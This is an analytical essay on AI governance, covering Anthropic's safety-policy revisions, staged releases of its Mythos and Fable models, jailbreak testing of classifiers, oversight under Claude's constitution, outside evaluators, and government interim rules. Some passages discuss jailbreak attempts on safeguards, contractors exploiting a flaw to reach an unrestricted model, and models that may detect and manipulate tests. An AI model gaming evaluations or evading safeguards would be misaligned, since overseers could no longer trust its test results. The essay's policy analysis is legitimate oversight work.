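According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), an earlier revision came after Anthropic finished one round of tests in 2024 three days past a three-month limit. The company then extended the limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The delay was trivial, and better tests may well be worth waiting for. But when a company changes a rule soon after breaking it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change fixes a flaw in the rule or excuses the breach.

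The narrower weapons threshold matters more. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make a novel weapon potentially far more damaging than past catastrophes. Since May 2026, the threshold has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The Next Web reported that, in August, Anthropic thought its models might significantly help the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Those models could therefore have met the old threshold.

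In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz now expects any leading AI company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model falls just short of it but is obviously dangerous. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but he wants companies to make some real sacrifices before changing one, especially when a model is about to cross it.

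Two weeks after Anthropic loosened its rule on biology by narrowing the threshold, it released a model with much broader biology restrictions than before, because it was "no longer certain" that blocking a few weapons-related topics was enough. Crossing the old threshold would also have required broader restrictions, so the new wording seems to have made little difference to protection at first. But it made the broader restrictions a choice that Anthropic can reverse.

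### Restricted access to Mythos

That model was part of the Mythos line. Anthropic had limited the line's release because it was worried by how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, but it set no date for this.

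Anthropic declared the condition met on 9 June, when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public. In fewer than 5 percent of sessions, its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity restrictions. By then Anthropic had announced that it was adding about 150 organizations to the programme, according to SecurityWeek.

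Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. The other restrictions took years to remove. Anthropic controlled both the restriction and its replacement, and it had a commercial reason to finish the replacement, since it could not sell its best model widely until then.

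Anthropic also judged its own test. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief trial. By the 3/n rule used earlier for rollups, 1,000 hours without a success is consistent with a rate as high as about one jailbreak every 330 hours. A hundred full-time attackers would work that many hours in less than a day. This is only a rough estimate, because the rule assumes that every hour of testing is equally likely to succeed. Anthropic claimed only that it could make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough to catch before people used them widely, not that they were impossible.

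Limited access had not been fully secure either. The Next Web reported that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw exposed Mythos Preview, without its biology classifiers, for about two weeks.

Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored them.

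The biology restriction on Fable 5 was a stopgap. Anthropic wrote that "for the time being" the model would pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and that it hoped to narrow the restriction as soon as possible. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz found the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Researchers who cannot use the best model for harmless work have good reason to press for a change, so this restriction should shrink faster than one that inconveniences only attackers.

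Anthropic has kept the two-form release. The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, dated 1 September, introduces the split with the words "As with previous models in this class". Anthropic released version 5.2 in the same way in November. Fable is generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The original restriction has therefore ended for most purposes, but the two-tier system that replaced it looks increasingly permanent. Anthropic decides who gets into the upper tier, and the predictions suggest it will keep that control.

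### Oversight during the current phase

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training to shape the model's character and judgement. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Training is imperfect, so a model could have flawed values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. Anthropic accepts that Claude might therefore defer to people in a case where acting against them would have been right.

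The constitution contains no test for when this phase ends. Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, but does not specify how much trust is enough, what evidence would establish it, or who besides Anthropic would decide.

A test may also become harder to write as models improve. Version 3.4 of the scaling policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". A model that behaves well because it has good values could produce the same results as one that behaves well because it has recognized a test. Researchers might eventually be able to tell them apart by examining the models' internal workings. Until they can, uncertainty should keep the priority in place, much as it kept ASL-3 in effect.

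The priority on human oversight could still gradually weaken in practice. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its main software. If people review a shrinking share of that work, oversight will weaken even if Claude never resists it and nobody edits the constitution. The share of Claude's work that people review would therefore be a better indicator of oversight than the constitution's wording.

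### Outside evaluators

The newest arrangements place outside evaluators inside the companies. METR's access to Anthropic has no known end date. METR has its own donors, and Anthropic can require only narrow redactions in its reports. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks. Transluce accepts no payment and cannot publish any results about OpenAI's internal models.

OpenAI's other three assessors, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, also publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

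The critics' main objection is that in both cases the company being examined can end the access. A company would be embarrassed to expel an evaluator that had just criticized it, but it could quietly decline to renew a short agreement. Transluce's six-week term therefore gives OpenAI more power than the right to request redactions does.

Evaluators have nevertheless published unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR had access to non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim.

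Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must then have no financial interest in Anthropic and must see nearly everything. Version 3.0 of the policy calls external review "an experiment", because no established organizations or procedures existed for it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so for the next one.

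Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to check part of that report against internal records. In a 24-minute review, the model called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them fully. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person in that time, but it is a poor substitute for an outsider in judging whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

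Members of Congress have pressed Anthropic to disclose more about three incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they asked whether the company would release METR's findings in full, and by what date. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Whether external review at Anthropic becomes routine may depend on how the company defines "highly capable". In February the definition covered a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic has since revised it twice, and in July it decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It argued, coherently, that the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration. But by August its clearest tests no longer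 detected improvements in its models, so whether a review becomes compulsory will depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement.

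## Interim government rules and oversight of AI

A company can revise its safety policy at any time, as Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026. Governments find it harder to revise a rule, and an interim rule often ends only when someone else finishes a law or a standard. Four such rules are the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, a computing threshold in a presidential order that October, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and China's Interim Measures for generative AI. By December 2026, none had been replaced as intended, and the presidential order had ended without a replacement.

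### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. These included testing models for dangers before release, guarding unreleased models against theft, and helping people recognize AI-generated content. According to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that the administration also said it would seek bipartisan legislation.

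Regulation was therefore meant to replace the promises, but no date was set, and nobody had the job of deciding when a regulation covered enough of the same issues. Congress has still not passed a general law on the safety of advanced models. California has passed one, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. A company could cite that law as a reason to drop the 2023 promises, and a critic could reply that it covers only some of the eight.

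The best evidence on which companies honour the commitments comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues, who scored 16 signatories, including the original seven, on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 54 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent. The scores partly measure openness, since a company that protects its models well but discloses little about it would score poorly. They also come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether companies have become less careful since 2023, or whether they would have done the same things without the commitments.

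Other outsiders had to ask signatories about their progress. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute reviewing all the signatories, emailed Amazon's press office to request a statement.

On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new voluntary accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the original seven companies, did not sign. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised.

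The accord had no dates at first. The White House published some in early December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

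The companies will probably meet the first deadline, because hiring an auditor is quick and commits them to little. An audit takes longer, could embarrass them, and has no completion deadline. If burdensome safeguards tend to weaken, the audit requirement is more likely to weaken than the requirement to hire an auditor.

The plan to replace the companies' commitments with regulation has also become vaguer. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation arrived, while the 2026 accord states only that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law "over time". This looks like the changes in description that came before some of the earlier arrangements became permanent, but it is weak evidence of that pattern because the accord came from a new administration that had never wanted the regulation. The 2023 commitments are best classed as kept unchanged, only in the sense that their exit condition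 has not clearly been met.

### A threshold that outlived its order

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. For each parameter and token, two operations go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to correct the parameter.

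Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Training a model five times as large on twice as much text takes ten times as many, or about 1.2 × 10^26.

 

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), would have covered only the larger of these two models, because it required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was explicitly temporary, applying only until the Commerce Secretary defined better technical conditions. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had settled on any, so the federal threshold lapsed without a replacement.

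By then state lawmakers had picked up the number. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which became law in 2025. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses it too. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of its own, at a tenth of the American figure. The laws differ most in who can change the number:

| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it |
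|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (rescinded) | 10^26 | The Commerce Secretary |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26, plus a cost test | A state agency, every year |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The legislature |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |

SB 1047 would have required the agency to update the definition by regulation, starting no later than 2027. An early version of California's SB 53 would similarly have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with an annual report containing recommendations, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from January 2027, as PolicyRisk explains, but it cannot change them.

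So only a legislature can now replace a number that a federal official was supposed to replace. This fits the prediction about copied numbers, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the proposed test was whether the number was still in place after five. Lawmakers may also have chosen 10^26 because they thought it was about right, and they had a legitimate reason to keep the power to change it, since the figure determines who must obey the law.

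Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. If the bill passed and covered SB 53, that law's threshold could stop applying without anyone amending it, then apply again when the three years ended.

### Whether a fixed number drifts

Critics of compute thresholds, such as the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argue that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. If the number required halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, well below the American threshold. The law would have drifted, no longer covering the models its authors had in mind.

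As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Raising the threshold would spare them but exempt more of the small but capable models. Lowering it would cover more of those models but also more unremarkable ones, so no single threshold fixes both problems.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Whether the Commission uses these powers promptly will be a good test of whether a built-in way to revise a number is enough to prevent drift.

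Defenders of the threshold, including the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, see it as a first filter that decides which models deserve a closer look. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second need about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could check its claim with simple arithmetic.

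Among developers that cross SB 53's compute threshold, the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as the National Law Review explains. A university that crosses the threshold therefore doesn't face the same duties as OpenAI, but the revenue test doesn't cover a powerful model that stays under the threshold, however rich its developer.

An alternative is to measure what a model can do, as agencies do under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they use a classified set of tests to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Such tests are a more direct measure of the danger than training compute, and could be the better definition that was meant to replace the 2023 order's interim threshold, at least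 for cyberattacks. But outsiders cannot check a classified test, and a developer cannot know the result until the model exists. The 10^26 threshold has probably spread partly because state lawmakers could copy it into a bill in one line, which they could not do with a secret benchmark.

### The EU's code of practice and its late standards

The AI Act sets general duties for companies that make general-purpose models, but leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to have complied with the law unless shown otherwise. Because standards take years to write, the Act provides for a code of practice that companies may rely on to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Commission published the code in July 2025.

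Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the underlying duties, which are mandatory. The code has more force than the White House commitments because a signatory that withdraws must still satisfy a regulator.

The code's intended successor is a long way off. The standards that the Commission requested in 2023 were for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and finishing them would not by itself replace the code. Even those are late. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to support:

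| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission originally proposed to start these duties once the standards were ready, with the new dates as a backstop. It made the fair point that companies could not sensibly prepare for rules whose details did not exist. But tying the duties to the standards also lets people who are slow to finish a standard delay the law, a weakness shared by Ethereum's difficulty bomb.

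When standards under the Act are late, the interim code for general-purpose models stays in use longer, so some protection continues. High-risk systems have no equivalent code, so the delay leaves people without the new protections for another year or more. A regulator that expects its permanent rules to be late may therefore do better with an imperfect interim code than with none.

The code may also shape whatever replaces it. Companies that have organized their testing and paperwork around it will want a standard that lets them keep those practices, and the people drafting the standard will already have the code to work from. If so, most of the code's contents could remain in force after it formally expires.

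### China's Interim Measures

China labels its rules as temporary in their title, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they make providers responsible for the legality of their training data and of what their models produce. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms.

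The Measures have no end date and no test for when the interim period is over. In Chinese lawmaking, "interim" often means that the authorities expect to revise a rule or that a full law may follow, but it sets no limit on how long either will take. In one case, China's interim regulations on value-added tax came into force in January 1994, and a permanent law replaced them only in January 2026.

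A general AI law has been under discussion for as long as the Measures have existed, and China's cabinet put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, ifeng reported. New legislation could replace the Measures, or it could add to them and leave the agencies' rules in force.

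If safeguards last when they give their operator control, the registration requirement should be among the most durable parts, because it lets the authorities see who is offering what and act before a service reaches the public. Dropping it from a permanent law would count against this prediction, but keeping it would be only modest support, since governments keep many registration schemes for ordinary administrative reasons.

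### Government testing bodies

In 2023, the United States and Britain each set up a body to test advanced models, but neither body began with a law of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science department and depends on companies' cooperation for access to models before release. The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. If the Commerce Secretary can rename the body this easily, the Secretary could probably also close it.

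CAISI's access to AI models depends on agreements that companies are free to refuse. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more in 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results. The June 2026 executive order, which came with no new money, added another voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners receive it.

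The government can sometimes stop a model from reaching users, as it did that month when it made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. But it has no general power to require testing before a model is released.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is at most $2 million for each of the five companies it has agreements with. In April 2026 the centre hired a director, who left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was still filling in as director in November. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

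Control of the centre has also been moving. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings the industry disliked, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and since the centre no longer publishes its results, outsiders would struggle to tell whether its findings had changed.

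The centre has survived a change of president and two changes of name, but it has become less stable and less open while the models have become more dangerous. This is closer to the erosion Rasmussen described than to the idea that government bodies reliably entrench themselves after a crisis.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that aims to make the centre permanent by putting it into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. An authorization only permits Congress to spend the money, so Congress would still have to approve the centre's funding each year.

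The centre currently depends on the continued goodwill of whoever runs the Commerce Department. If a statute established it, abolishing it would normally take another law, so it would continue by default. The House Science Committee's draft bill (2026) still leaves room for reorganization, since it would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre within the department or turn it into its own agency.

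The bill has some unusual supporters for a measure about oversight. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and backing, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Companies may value a federal tester because its approval reassures customers, or because they would rather deal with one office than with many states. Their support makes the centre more likely to last, but they are supporting a centre whose tests they can refuse. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Senator Cantwell's principles for an AI law, released in October, include a federal testing role. At least one House bill would require some models to be evaluated before release. If testing becomes compulsory, the number of companies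 that still back the centre would be a better measure of their commitment to it.
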